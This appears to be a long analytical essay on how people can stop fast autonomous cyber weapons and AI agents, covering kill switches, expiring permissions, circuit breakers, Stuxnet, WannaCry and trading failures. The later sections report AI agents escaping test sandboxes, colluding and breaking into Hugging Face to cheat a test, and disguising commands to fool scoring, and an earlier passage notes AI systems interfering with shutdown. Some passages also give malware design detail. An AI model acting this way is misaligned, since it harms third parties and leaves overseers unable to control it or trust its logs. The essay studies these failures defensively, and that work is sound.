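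If it did work that way, the last decision a human would have to make is to switch it on. The person who did so would know which traffic patterns count as an attack, but not who would attack, when, or through whose computers. The opponent controls much of this. In Snowden's example, an attacker in China makes an attack appear to come from Russia, and the United States hits a Russian hospital in response. The software would correctly detect an attack but strike the wrong target, and an opponent who understood the trigger could cause this on purpose.

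Once an attack arrives, a person has no realistic chance to veto the response. But deactivating the system should be much easier than deactivating A's program, because it runs on its owner's equipment and the staff don't have to send an order through a hostile network. They can switch it off before an attack, or after the first bad response and before the next. But switching off the whole system would also remove the blocking, possibly in the middle of a real attack, so the person at the switch has a strong reason to hesitate.

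### A step chosen by an AI agent

An AI agent may have no fixed trigger. The model that drives it produces each step from the results of the previous one, and any step could be harmful. Suppose A gives an agent access to B's network and the goal of keeping the missile sites from firing. The agent might block messages, as A's program does. It might also delete user accounts, or cut power to a site by shutting off a line that also supplies a nearby village.

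The last decision a human must make here is to set the agent's goal and permissions. At that point the person knows what the agent should achieve and which tools it has, but perhaps not which machines it will affect. The ICRC has a related concern that weapons using machine learning can change their behaviour after an attack begins and apply force in ways the user did not foresee. Even an agent that learns nothing during the operation can surprise its user by reaching a part of the network that nobody had described to it.

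Agents tend to be slower than simple programs, which gives a human operator some time to intervene. The agent in Columbus's account needed 29 seconds to switch methods, long enough for an attentive operator to press a stop button. But it is hard to know when to press it, because the same kind of step can be harmless or harmful. Resetting a password may be routine, or it may lock a power station's staff out of their controls. At one step every 29 seconds, an agent would take about 1,000 steps in an eight-hour shift, and the operator would have to spot the few harmful ones.

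If the agent runs on a model that its owner controls, the owner can prevent further steps by cutting off access to the model. But this doesn't remove what the agent has left behind, which could include a small program that waits for a certain time or condition, as A's program does. No person would have chosen that trigger, and the operators might switch off the agent and believe the operation is over without knowing that the program exists.

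### How a ship's close-in gun differs

For more than 40 years, warships have carried weapons that fire when something matches a profile. The US Navy's Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles at very short range, firing up to 4,500 rounds a minute. A dissertation chapter, *Typology of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, cites the Navy's description of it as able to search for, detect and evaluate targets autonomously. When it runs in that mode, the last decision a human has to make is to switch it on, as with a cyber weapon that waits for a condition. But the ship's crew has far more time and information at that point than the people using the cyber weapon.

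On 30 January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx gun against a missile that the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, had fired at it in the Red Sea. Navy Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) cites a defence official's confirmation of that distance. Lendon's *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship* quotes a former Navy captain's estimate that the missile was flying at about 600 miles an hour and was four seconds from impact when the gun destroyed it, after a burst of two to three seconds. Lendon doesn't say whether a sailor ordered the burst or the gun fired automatically.

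A missile flying at 600 miles an hour covers eight miles in 48 seconds. The ship's defensive missiles normally engage targets beyond that distance. A crew that detects the missile eight miles away can follow it on radar for most of a minute before the gun fires. That leaves time for the outside checks that A's operators can't make, and in daylight the crew may even see the missile. The crew also has the controls on board. Once the gun starts firing, a sailor who reacts in a quarter of a second can stop it after about 19 of the 150 to 225 rounds in a full burst. A's program finishes blocking a site in a ten-thousandth of the time a two-second burst takes.

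The ICRC notes that supervised guns of this kind let the user cancel or suspend an attack when necessary, and that armed forces generally use autonomous weapons against objects that are military by nature, mostly where there are no civilians. Very few civilian objects fly low and straight at a warship at 600 miles an hour. In cyber operations, however, a computer that carries military messages may look exactly like one that carries radar data for an airport, and may even be the same machine.

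Bode and Watts would object that this makes the gun crew sound too powerful. They describe the operator's role in specific targeting decisions by air-defence systems as "essentially meaningless", and they criticise campaigners who accept such systems because a human can override them. ARI takes a similar view of the Patriot operator in the Tornado case. Both are right that an operator can have time to press a button without having time to judge. Stopping the gun by mistake may also lose the ship, so the crew will let it fire in almost any case of doubt.

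Still, "essentially meaningless" seems too strong for a crew that has tracked a missile for 40 seconds, though close to accurate for one that first sees it with four seconds left. Unlike with A's program at its first site, the crew can physically veto the gun after the trigger, but whether they can use that veto well depends on what they knew before the last few seconds.

### Does a microsecond response mean that nobody can stop it?

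Concluding that nobody can stop a weapon because it responds in microseconds requires two further assumptions: that people can't act before the trigger, and that there is nothing left to save after the first engagement. Where both are true, the inference is sound.

In both cases, nobody can veto a single engagement after its trigger. Nobody can spare the first missile site once the radar detects the aircraft, or call back a strike that a system like MonsterMind has already sent. In this sense, Vignard is right that automated network defences already act beyond real-time human control. But the owner still has some control, since they can turn the system off.

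An owner can still have time to stop a weapon that responds in microseconds, provided the weapon waits for months before acting and the owner can reach it during the wait. If A's program were a thousand times faster, its operators would lose less than a millisecond of the seven weeks in which they could stop it.

It is partly true when one activation allows many engagements. If nobody acts before the trigger, the first engagement can't be stopped, but whether the others can be depends on how far apart in time they are. Suppose the operators notice the problem only when the first site goes down, and again need about nine minutes (541 seconds) to stop the program.

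| Time between sites | Sites blocked before the program stops | Sites saved |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1 | 11 |
| 5 minutes | 2 | 10 |
| 1 minute | 10 | 2 |
| 1 second | 12 | 0 |

In every row, the program blocks each site in 200 microseconds, so response time can't explain the difference between rows. The operators need a gap of more than 49 seconds between sites to save even the last one. A's designers chose half an hour for disguise, which also happens to give the commander a good chance of stopping most of the attack. An attacker who wanted all twelve sites down before the aircraft arrived would choose a gap of a second or less, and then deactivating the program would be useful only before the trigger.

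A limit on the number of engagements would help in that case. The UN expert group on autonomous weapons considered one in a July 2024 draft text, which the advocacy group Article 36 reproduces in its *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024). Under the draft, states would limit how many engagements a weapon can undertake, how long it operates and over how large an area. They would also ensure that a human can deactivate the weapon after activation "and/or" that the weapon can destroy or deactivate itself.

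Article 36 welcomes these limits but warns against treating deactivation and self-destruction as solutions in themselves. One reason for caution is that, because of the "and/or", a program that deletes itself 100 minutes after its trigger would seem to meet the requirement even if no order could reach it. With half an hour between sites, it would block four of them before deleting itself. With a second between sites, it would block all twelve in the first 11 seconds, more than an hour and a half before deleting itself.

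## Which designs let people stop a weapon that is faster than they are?

Designers can change almost every part of the veto condition except how fast people react. A design can shorten some of the five steps from noticing a problem to stopping the weapon, delay the point of no return, or limit the harm when the person is too late.

Raymond, Conti and colleagues (2013), in *A Control Measure Framework to Limit Collateral Damage*, surveyed malicious software from 1982 onwards and found that even some very early viruses had controls to limit unintended damage. With what they call an active control, someone outside the software decides what it does next, which requires a working connection. With a passive control, the software acts only on what it detects around it, so its designers must have foreseen the situation.

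### A stop order over a command link

The most direct design is a stop command sent to the weapon. Flame, malware that researchers identified in 2012, had a version of this. According to Raymond and colleagues, its command servers could send a module that wiped Flame from an infected machine.

A stop order makes the last two steps possible, sending and taking effect, but it doesn't help an operator who hasn't noticed the problem. Checking for orders more often lets the program stop sooner but also makes it easier to detect. If state A's program checks every hour, it contacts its owners 1,176 times in the seven quiet weeks, and B's technicians could spot any of those contacts. Checking once a day cuts this to 49, but the program may then keep working for up to a day after the commander tells it to stop.

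The order to stop can't reach a program on a network with no outside connection, and an opponent can disconnect a network by unplugging a cable. The more copies a weapon has, the less likely the order is to reach all of them. If there are 100 copies and each has a 99 percent chance of receiving the order, the chance that all of them receive it is about 37 percent, assuming the failures are independent.

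An opponent who can forge the shutdown order can switch the weapon off. The usual protection is a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The signature prevents forgery, but an opponent can still block the signed order.

### Permission that lapses

A time-limited authorisation lets a weapon act only for a set period after the latest renewal. If no renewal arrives, the weapon stops when that period ends, whereas a weapon that relies on a stop order keeps acting until it receives one.

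Suppose a program performs 1,000 actions a second and needs its owner's permission to keep acting. The owner's control system renews that permission every second with a timestamped message, and the permission expires two seconds after the timestamp. When the commander decides to stop the program, her staff switch off the renewals. The program can then act for another one to two seconds, depending on when the last renewal was sent, which is enough time for 1,000 to 2,000 more actions.

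The limit also applies to copies that nobody can find, because a copy doesn't need to receive a message to stop. But it applies to each copy separately, so 100 copies could perform up to 200,000 actions between them. It also makes the weapon less reliable, since any copy out of contact for two seconds stops working, even if the cause is an ordinary network fault.

With a longer permission term, the program can keep running through longer faults and needs fewer messages, but it can also take more actions after people decide to stop it. The table assumes two renewals per term and a program that needs permission continuously for seven weeks.

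| Length of permission | Most actions by one copy after a decision to stop | Renewals in seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 2,000 | 4.2 million |
| 1 minute | 60,000 | 141,000 |
| 1 hour | 3.6 million | 2,352 |
| 1 day | 86.4 million | 98 |

A two-second term suits a defensive system on its owner's network, where frequent messages use few resources and don't need to be hidden. It would not work for a program that has to stay hidden, because the messages could expose it.

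The short term also helps only after the commander has decided to stop the program. If she needs a minute to notice the problem, understand it and decide, the program performs 60,000 actions in that minute and at most 2,000 more before the term lapses. Halving the term would prevent up to 1,000 actions, but noticing the problem ten seconds earlier would prevent 10,000.

Nobody can renew a permission by hand every second for long, so software has to send the renewals while a person watches and can switch them off. This is human supervision, with the advantage that the weapon stops if the link breaks. A person could renew an hourly permission by hand, which is closer to human approval, though they may do it out of habit.

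B can also stop the weapon by blocking the renewals. That protects bystanders, but A's commanders would probably object to a weapon that B can disable by unplugging a cable. Renewals need signatures too, because forged ones would keep the weapon running. The program also has to measure the term correctly, which is difficult if it relies on the clock of a machine that B controls.

Designers must also decide whether a copy that shut down when it lost contact can restart once contact returns. A restarted copy may act again after everyone thinks the operation is over, but if restarting is impossible, the owner loses the weapon after a brief fault.

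### A fixed expiry date

An expiry date works without a link. The program checks the machine's date and stops if it is later than a date its designers chose. Worms already had expiry dates in the early 2000s. Raymond and colleagues list Code Red II, which was to end on 1 October 2001, and Welchia, which was to end on 1 January 2004. MyDoom, an email worm, was set to stop spreading after 12 February 2004.

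The expiry date limits how long the weapon can do harm if nobody completes the human steps, though it doesn't shorten any of them. Suppose A's program expires the day after the planned raid, and the commander calls the raid off a week beforehand but can't reach the program. An exercise by B's air force could still set it off during the next eight days, but not after that.

If A postpones the raid by two weeks, however, it loses the weapon and has to break in again, so planners have a reason to set the expiry date far later than they expect to need. A wrong clock can also end the program too early or leave it running too long, and B's technicians can set the clock wrong on purpose if they discover the date.

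### Limits on targets, network area and copies

Designers can have a program check which system it has reached before it does any damage, stay within a certain part of a network, or make only a limited number of copies. These limits mostly don't give people more time to stop the program, but they reduce how often people need to veto it. A stop order is also more likely to reach every copy when there are fewer of them.

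A blog post published by the ICRC (2021) lists kill switches and restricting a weapon to certain ranges of network addresses as well-known safeguards. It adds that such restrictions depend on the operation, so an armed force may be able to specify them only shortly before use. Addresses are an imperfect guide to location, because many networks translate them at the boundary. Checking for particular equipment is usually more precise.

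Raymond and colleagues argue that target lists and similar controls can confine a weapon to specific systems, but warn that these controls depend on accurate intelligence. A target list can't protect an airport that the weapon's operators don't know about, for example. A narrow check can also make the weapon miss its real target if the adversary replaces the equipment.

If somebody finds the program before it acts, the conditions it checks for may also reveal the target and suggest who wrote the program. The designers of Gauss, malware from 2012, avoided this by encrypting the harmful part with a key that the program could derive only from the configuration of the intended machine. This hid the target, but it also prevented anyone else from checking what Gauss would do and to whom. Researchers had still not deciphered the encrypted part when Raymond and colleagues wrote.

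Limits on copying are easy to get wrong because a limit on each copy doesn't limit the total. The Melissa virus of 1999 emailed itself to only 50 of each victim's contacts, but each of those people could pass it to 50 more, so three rounds could reach 125,000 people.

The Morris worm of 1988 checked whether a machine already had a copy. Its author made it copy itself anyway one time in seven, so that it would be harder to eradicate, but he underestimated how fast it would spread, and it slowed much of ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. He had reason to fear that defenders would exploit the check. Code Red, a later worm, left a computer alone if it contained a file with a particular name, so anyone who knew this could protect a machine by creating the file. WannaCry, a worm from 2017, had an accidental off-switch that an outsider could trigger.

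The safest way to limit a weapon's copies is to design it so that it never copies itself automatically. Raymond and colleagues note that this makes attacks more precise but less reliable, because someone then has to open an email or carry the software to the target.

### A slower rate, or a delay before the irreversible step

Limiting how often a weapon can act gives people more time to stop it before each action after the first. In Section 2, an operator needed 541 seconds to stop A's program. A program performing 1,000 actions a second would perform 541,000 in that time. To perform only ten, it would have to wait about 54 seconds between actions.

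The effect is even larger with self-copying software. If each machine infected by the Slammer worm had sent one probe a second instead of 4,000, the number of infected machines would have doubled about every 11 hours, and the worm would have taken about a week to reach 75,000 machines. Administrators could have blocked it long before then.

A rate limit also gives the opponent more time. For a defensive system, it may defeat the purpose, since a flood of attacks can outrun a program allowed to block only one connection a minute. Like any limit per copy, it also becomes less effective as the number of copies grows.

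A delay can apply only to permanent actions, so that the weapon still takes reversible ones at once. A's program already works this way, but in the example in Section 2 its ten-minute wait left the commander only 59 seconds to spare. Doubling the delay would leave her almost 11 minutes, but it would also give B's technicians more time to disconnect the site and save its software.

The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* similarly argues that designers may need to make decision-support systems work at "human speed" so that people can still exercise judgement. As with ARI's five-second pause, though, a delay only helps operators who get an alert and can reach the program.

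What the program does when it receives no answer also matters. If A's program overwrites a site unless somebody objects, nobody can stop it once the link is lost. If it overwrites only after receiving fresh permission, a lost link leaves the site blocked but recoverable. This second design probably prevents A from doing much of the lasting damage it otherwise could, because the attack itself may cut the link.

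### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is an automatic rule that people set in advance to halt a system when a measurement passes a limit. Stock exchanges use them to pause trading when prices fall too far. In a weapon, the machine performs all five steps itself, applying what its designers understood and decided beforehand. If the rule runs alongside the weapon's own code, it can prevent even the first engagement.

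A's designers could make the program halt if it finds civil aviation data passing through a missile site. That would protect the airport, but only if the designers had foreseen the danger to airports. A broader rule, such as halting when any machine outside the twelve sites loses its connection, could catch harms that nobody had foreseen, but it would also halt the program when a machine lost its connection for harmless reasons.

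Even rare false alarms can halt a fast program often. If a program performs 1,000 actions a second and its circuit breaker wrongly trips once in a million actions, it will halt about every 17 minutes. Operators may then loosen the limit or get used to restarting the program without checking why it halted. An opponent who works out the rule can also trip the breaker on purpose, for example by sending fake airport data through every missile site.

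The measurement can also fail. If the program can't detect the equipment that serves the airport, a rule about that equipment won't help. The rule should run outside any AI model it is meant to stop, because in tests some AI systems have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

### Effects that can be reversed

Making a weapon's effects reversible delays the point of no return, sometimes indefinitely. Blocking messages is already reversible. A's program could encrypt a site's software instead of overwriting it. If A kept the key, restoring the site would require only that key and a way to deliver it.

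The drawback for A is that B may also be able to reverse the effect. Blocked messages can start flowing again as soon as B's technicians find the program, while overwritten software takes time to replace. A may not mind this if it needs the missile sites down for only one night, but it will if it wants them down for a month.

Reversal can also come too late for the people affected. Restoring the radar picture after an hour doesn't undo a collision that happened in the first ten minutes. A has to keep the key and its access for as long as it might need to repair the damage, which is difficult if the technicians wipe or disconnect the machines. Reversibility therefore works best with a way to notice harm quickly.

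### Stuxnet

Stuxnet is the best-documented case because researchers recovered and analyzed the software. Its apparent target was the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where small industrial computers called controllers ran the equipment that spun the centrifuges. Engineers programmed these controllers from Windows computers using Siemens's Step 7 software.

The security company Symantec explains in its *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) that these Windows computers probably had no internet connection. The attackers therefore couldn't rely on sending commands during the attack, so they built everything needed for the sabotage into the program. Liivoja and Väljataga note that Stuxnet needed human help to get into the plant's systems but could then manipulate data there without real-time instructions.

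Stuxnet's target check was very strict. According to Raymond and colleagues, it would interfere only with particular Siemens controllers connected to frequency converters (devices that set motor speed) from one Iranian or one Finnish manufacturer. One type of controller had to be attached to an array of at least 33 converters, and the other to six groups of 164 drives. Stuxnet also hid its changes from the plant's engineers, which made it very hard for the victims to notice that there was anything to stop.

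The limits on Stuxnet's spread were much weaker, and they weakened over time. *Stuxnet 0.5* (McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues) describes a version that was in circulation as early as November 2007 and could spread only through infected Step 7 project files. Later versions also spread through USB sticks and several Windows vulnerabilities. These added routes made Stuxnet more likely to reach an isolated machine, but also more likely to spread elsewhere.

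Between June 2009 and May 2010 the attackers planted Stuxnet in five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. Each copy recorded the machines it had passed through, which let Symantec trace about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones. The traced machines belonged to 1,800 network domains, far more than five organisations would have. Stuxnet could spread only over local networks and through things people carried or shared, such as USB sticks and project files, so Symantec concluded that it had escaped through the organisations' partners.

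Symantec says a copy of Stuxnet on a USB stick deleted itself after infecting three machines. Raymond and colleagues say this limit didn't work, and nor did another that should have made the copy delete itself after 21 days. Symantec is the better source for what the designers intended, because it examined the code, while Raymond and colleagues rely on a blog post. But its analysis doesn't prove that the limit worked on every stick. Even a working limit would have been weak, because it applied to each stick and not to the total number of infections. If each newly infected machine passed Stuxnet to one fresh stick, the number of new infections could triple every round and pass 100,000 in the eleventh.

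By 29 September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60 percent of them in Iran. The count included only machines that could contact Stuxnet's command servers, so it missed isolated computers like the ones the attackers most wanted to reach.

Stuxnet's attackers could send new code to infected computers with internet access through two servers that the computers reported to. Stuxnet could also uninstall itself, so the attackers could in principle have ordered many copies to remove themselves. Copies on a local network could update one another, so if somebody had brought in an updated copy, it might have spread the order to machines without internet access.

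That opportunity didn't last. An antivirus company reported Stuxnet on 17 June 2010, and by 20 July Symantec was monitoring traffic to Stuxnet's servers. Defenders redirected the two server addresses so that the attackers could no longer control infected computers. Iran also appears to have blocked connections to them in August. These were sensible ways to protect the victims, but they also took away the attackers' most direct way to call the software back.

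The remaining safeguard was an expiry date, which Stuxnet checked when it installed itself, quitting if the date was later than 24 June 2012. A check at installation stops new infections but doesn't by itself remove copies that are already running. The expiry date was also three years after the first infection that Symantec traced, and almost 21 months after Symantec counted 100,000 infected computers. It could stop Stuxnet from spreading indefinitely, but it came far too late to keep it in Iran.

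Raymond and colleagues judge that the controls kept collateral damage to a minimum, since Stuxnet did nothing to machinery that failed its target check. This is fair for physical damage, but Stuxnet also infected tens of thousands of computers outside Iran. Somebody had to find and remove it, and the owners could not know at first that it was harmless to their equipment. Without the target check, the same spread could have damaged factories in many countries.

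### Is a limit set in advance human control?

Several of these designs work without anyone making a decision during the attack. People disagree about whether that counts as human control.

Boulanin and colleagues think limits set in advance can be part of human control. Their control measures include ways to deactivate the weapon and limits on its type of target, duration, area and effects. They recommend combining these with control over the surroundings and human supervision. On this view, people control a weapon by deciding what it can do, and a machine that enforces the decision is carrying out their instructions. The machine may do so more reliably than a bored supervisor, and it still works when the communications link fails.

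In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook (2019) reports a historical argument against one proposed standard for human control, which would require a means of quickly aborting an attack. Nobody can call back a thrown stone, and armies have long accepted weapons that they can't stop after launch. A rule that excluded all of these would address little of what is new in autonomous weapons. The argument applies well to software, because programmers write its instructions ahead of time even when an operator will later supervise it.

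One objection is that a limit only moves the decision to a time when people know less. Boulanin and colleagues themselves warn that autonomy puts more distance in time, space and understanding between a decision to use force and its consequences. The ICRC insists that the people who carry out attacks must make context-dependent judgements and can't hand this responsibility to software. A's target list works exactly as its operators intended but still leaves the airport unprotected.

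This also weakens the comparison with a stone, which lands within seconds, before much can change, whereas A's program waits seven weeks. Cook, a US Air Force lawyer, proposes three measures of control that take this difference into account: how long the weapon can act after people lose the ability to abort or divert it, how large an area it can reach, and how precisely it distinguishes targets. An air-to-air missile is out of human control for a few minutes. A landmine does very badly on the first measure because it never switches itself off or contacts an operator.

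Cook lets a strong result on one factor make up for weak results on others, so Stuxnet might pass. It could act for years and spread around the world, but it was extremely selective about what it damaged. Cook's test seems too generous. A precise target check makes up for a long wait only if the information behind it stays correct. Otherwise the program will reliably hit the wrong target, and this becomes more likely the longer it waits.

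Limits set in advance give people control over the worst case, including how many engagements can happen and for how long, but they don't let anyone reconsider a particular engagement in light of new information. An armed force that wants both must make its last decision closer to the attack. If A's commander must renew the program's permission each morning, after her staff have rechecked the twelve sites, that decision will be at most a day old when the radar detects the aircraft, instead of seven weeks old. Her staff would still have to ask who else uses the equipment at the seventh site.

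## How long have people taken to stop fast automated systems?

No public account describes a state stopping its own autonomous cyber weapon partway through an attack, but there are good records of people trying to stop trading software, a worm and AI agents. The quickest human stop took 45 minutes, and in the slowest case nobody noticed the problem for about three months. The sample is biased towards slow stops, because a fault fixed in ten seconds rarely leads to an official report, but the cases are still useful for working out where the time went.

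### The crash of May 2010

Trading programs act in microseconds, and exchanges record the time of every trade. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply and largely recovered within about half an hour. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, attributed the crash to nervous investors and one large seller. At 2:32 p.m. a fund manager's program began selling E-Minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

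WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the fund's program sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought what the program first sold, then started selling too. Their trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45. At 2:45:28 an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Drum (2010) quotes the official report's finding that prices stabilised when trading resumed at 2:45:33.

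The pause may well have caused the recovery. According to SEC slides (2010), the rebound began with the pause, and CME Group (2010) argues that it gave traders a chance to enter, change or cancel orders. But CME has an interest in praising its own safeguard, and we can't tell from a single crash whether buyers would have returned anyway.

Traders had been watching prices fall for several minutes by then, but the pause did not require anyone to press a button. Five seconds gives a person very little time to understand a falling market, so other programs may have made most of the useful responses during the pause.

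The program that had started the slide kept selling after the pause, until 2:51, even as prices rose. In the terms used for weapons, the exchange limited the harm without deactivating the system that was causing it.

The pause covered only E-Minis, and many individual shares kept falling, partly because trading firms had automatic pauses of their own. These protected each firm, but when many firms stopped trading at once, few buyers remained and some shares sold for a penny. That evening the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at the most distorted prices.

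### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, software at the US trading firm Knight Capital began sending unintended orders. While processing 212 small customer orders, it sent millions of orders over 45 minutes and made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second, according to the SEC's order against the firm. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) puts the losses at more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of delay in stopping the software.

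*Knight Capital Agrees to $12 Million Settlement for 2012 Errors* (2015) reports the regulator's finding that the firm ignored dozens of error messages before the unwanted trading began. The messages were automatic emails, and the first arrived about an hour and a half before the market opened. Knight had not designed them as alarms, and its staff generally didn't read them.

Once the market opened, the engineers' main difficulty was understanding the fault. They looked for the cause while the software kept trading, and one attempted repair made things worse. Seven of the firm's eight servers had the correct new code, and the eighth was still running old code. The engineers removed the new code from the seven, which then began to fail in the same way as the eighth.

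Knight could have limited its losses by disconnecting the software before looking for the cause. But it had no procedure for this, and disconnecting a trading system during market hours is an expensive mistake if the fault is minor. Staff can stop a system much faster if they are allowed to switch it off before anyone has diagnosed the fault.

### Price jumps too fast for anyone to stop

Some market events end before a person could intervene. Neil Johnson and colleagues searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden jumps, in which a price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8 percent. Their preprint, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), describes frequent crashes lasting less than 650 milliseconds and upward spikes lasting less than 950. In the version published in 2013, they counted 18,520 jumps shorter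 than a second and a half, or more than ten per trading day.

A person can press a button in 650 milliseconds but can't work out in that time whether a price is falling because of bad news or a faulty program. Johnson and colleagues point out that markets have no real-time controller, so regulators must rely on choosing good rules beforehand.

Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, agree that fast trading makes it extremely difficult to intervene. They also find that liquidity, the supply of willing buyers and sellers, plays a dominant role in these jumps, so machine speed is probably only part of the explanation. The count covers price movements whether or not they did serious damage, and a small jump that reverses a second later may cost nobody much.

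### The rules now in force, and what doesn't carry over

US rules now combine checks on individual orders with pauses in trading. The SEC's 2010 market access rule requires brokers to have controls over the orders they send to exchanges. Mondaq explains that these controls must deal with erroneous and duplicate orders, and with orders above preset credit and capital limits. The rule already applied to Knight in 2012, but the firm had not built adequate controls. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* also lists controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

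Exchanges also limit how far prices can move. For most of the day, shares in most large US companies can't trade more than 5 percent away from their recent average price. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. A 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close normally halts the whole US stock market for 15 minutes, as it did four times in March 2020. These pauses would not stop every failure like Knight's, because a firm can lose a large sum on millions of unwanted trades without moving any one price very far.

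Exchanges can enforce such rules because they own the system that trades run on. When CME pauses a market, the pause reaches every trading program at once, including faulty ones that nobody has identified. State A's order to stop its program would have to cross State B's network and reach every copy.

Exchanges can also cancel trades hours after they happen, but A can't undo an air accident or the overwriting of a missile site's software. No enemy is trying to disconnect the exchange from its own computers, whereas B's technicians have good reason to cut A's connection.

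### WannaCry

WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded payment, began spreading on the morning of 12 May 2017. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. Victims noticed quickly because the program displayed its demand on their screens.

About seven hours after the first infections, a British security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, found an unregistered web address in the worm's code and registered it for about ten dollars. He wanted to measure the worm's spread and did not know that registering the address would do anything else. But each copy tried to contact that address before it encrypted anything, and quit if it got an answer, so registering it stopped most new copies from doing damage.

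Few people could have planned on this. Hutchins had no authority over the worm, no connection to its creators and, at first, no idea that he had stopped it. It took seven hours for a capable person to come across a weakness in its design. If its creators had left out the check that made it vulnerable, the same researcher working at the same speed would not have stopped it.

The off-switch didn't restore files that the worm had already encrypted, protect computers that couldn't reach the address, or stop versions without the check, which appeared within days. Other attackers tried to knock the address offline, which could have restarted the worm. Even so, seven hours was soon enough to prevent a great deal of harm. It would have been far too late to stop the Slammer worm, which reached almost all its victims in ten minutes.

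### An espionage campaign run through Claude

Anthropic detected the espionage campaign described in Section 1 in mid-September 2025. It spent about ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims. Its public report doesn't include how long the hackers had been active before they were detected, so outsiders can't tell whether detecting the campaign took longer than stopping it.

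Anthropic, which supplied the model, stopped the campaign. The hackers could presumably have halted it themselves at any of the few points where they made decisions, but they wanted it to continue. Anthropic could cut off a known account almost instantly, but it took ten days to work out which accounts belonged to the operation and what they had done. Banning an account doesn't recover stolen data.

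### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to stay in isolated environments, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to try to cheat on the test.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

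The agents first ran a command on one of Hugging Face's servers on Saturday 11 July. Less than 13 hours later, according to OpenAI's technical report, they had administrator-level access across several groups of servers. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. These actions, which include preparations on other companies' systems, averaged one every 22 seconds overall and one every 11 seconds on 11 July, the busiest day. An attentive person would have had time to interrupt the attack at thousands of points.

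Hugging Face's security tools picked up signs of the attack. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) explains that the company failed to raise the priority of these alerts, so nobody put them together during the attack. TechTrenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* reports that an AI system connected the signals but did not alert the on-call team. The intruder spread over a weekend, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

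The last recorded action, on Monday 13 July, came after Hugging Face's security team cut network access. TechTrenches gives 16 July as the date of containment, but that is the day the company announced the intrusion. The security team may be only partly responsible for ending the attack, because Wijk and colleagues found that it wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. They don't know why so many ended then.

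OpenAI had weeks to act. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents overloaded an internal service. After another alert the next day, staff took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They restarted the tests on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were on the internet again.

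On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI received the alert that finally led it to stop the agents. Staff began stopping the tests, and on 20 July they connected the two events and put the first containment measures in place, so the main response took about a day. By 23 July they had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down, but they later found one more version and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

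Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI supplied the dates of the alerts, because METR's investigation did not cover the company's response. The dates are more credible because they don't make the company look good.

In about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, Wijk and colleagues also found that an agent had successfully disguised which command it ran. The agents made these small changes to fool the test's scoring, not to escape a supervisor. But an operator who relies on an agent's own log could also be misled about what the agent did.

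### Anthropic's evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude had broken into real systems belonging to a total of three organisations. A misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet, although Claude had been told that they were not.

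The earliest break-ins dated from April and went undetected for between 12 and 16 weeks. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and identified all three incidents the next day. It notified the organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach had not noticed the break-ins.

Stopping the evaluations could only prevent new cases, because the runs that caused this harm were already over. The agents in these incidents mostly stopped attacking when their runs ended, so the long delay doesn't mean that any of them attacked for three months.

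In one case an automatic system did better than the people involved. An agent published a malicious package on PyPI, a public software registry. The registry's security system removed it after about an hour, with no help from Anthropic. By then 15 real systems had downloaded and run the package, including one at a security company whose credentials the agent then used to gain further access.

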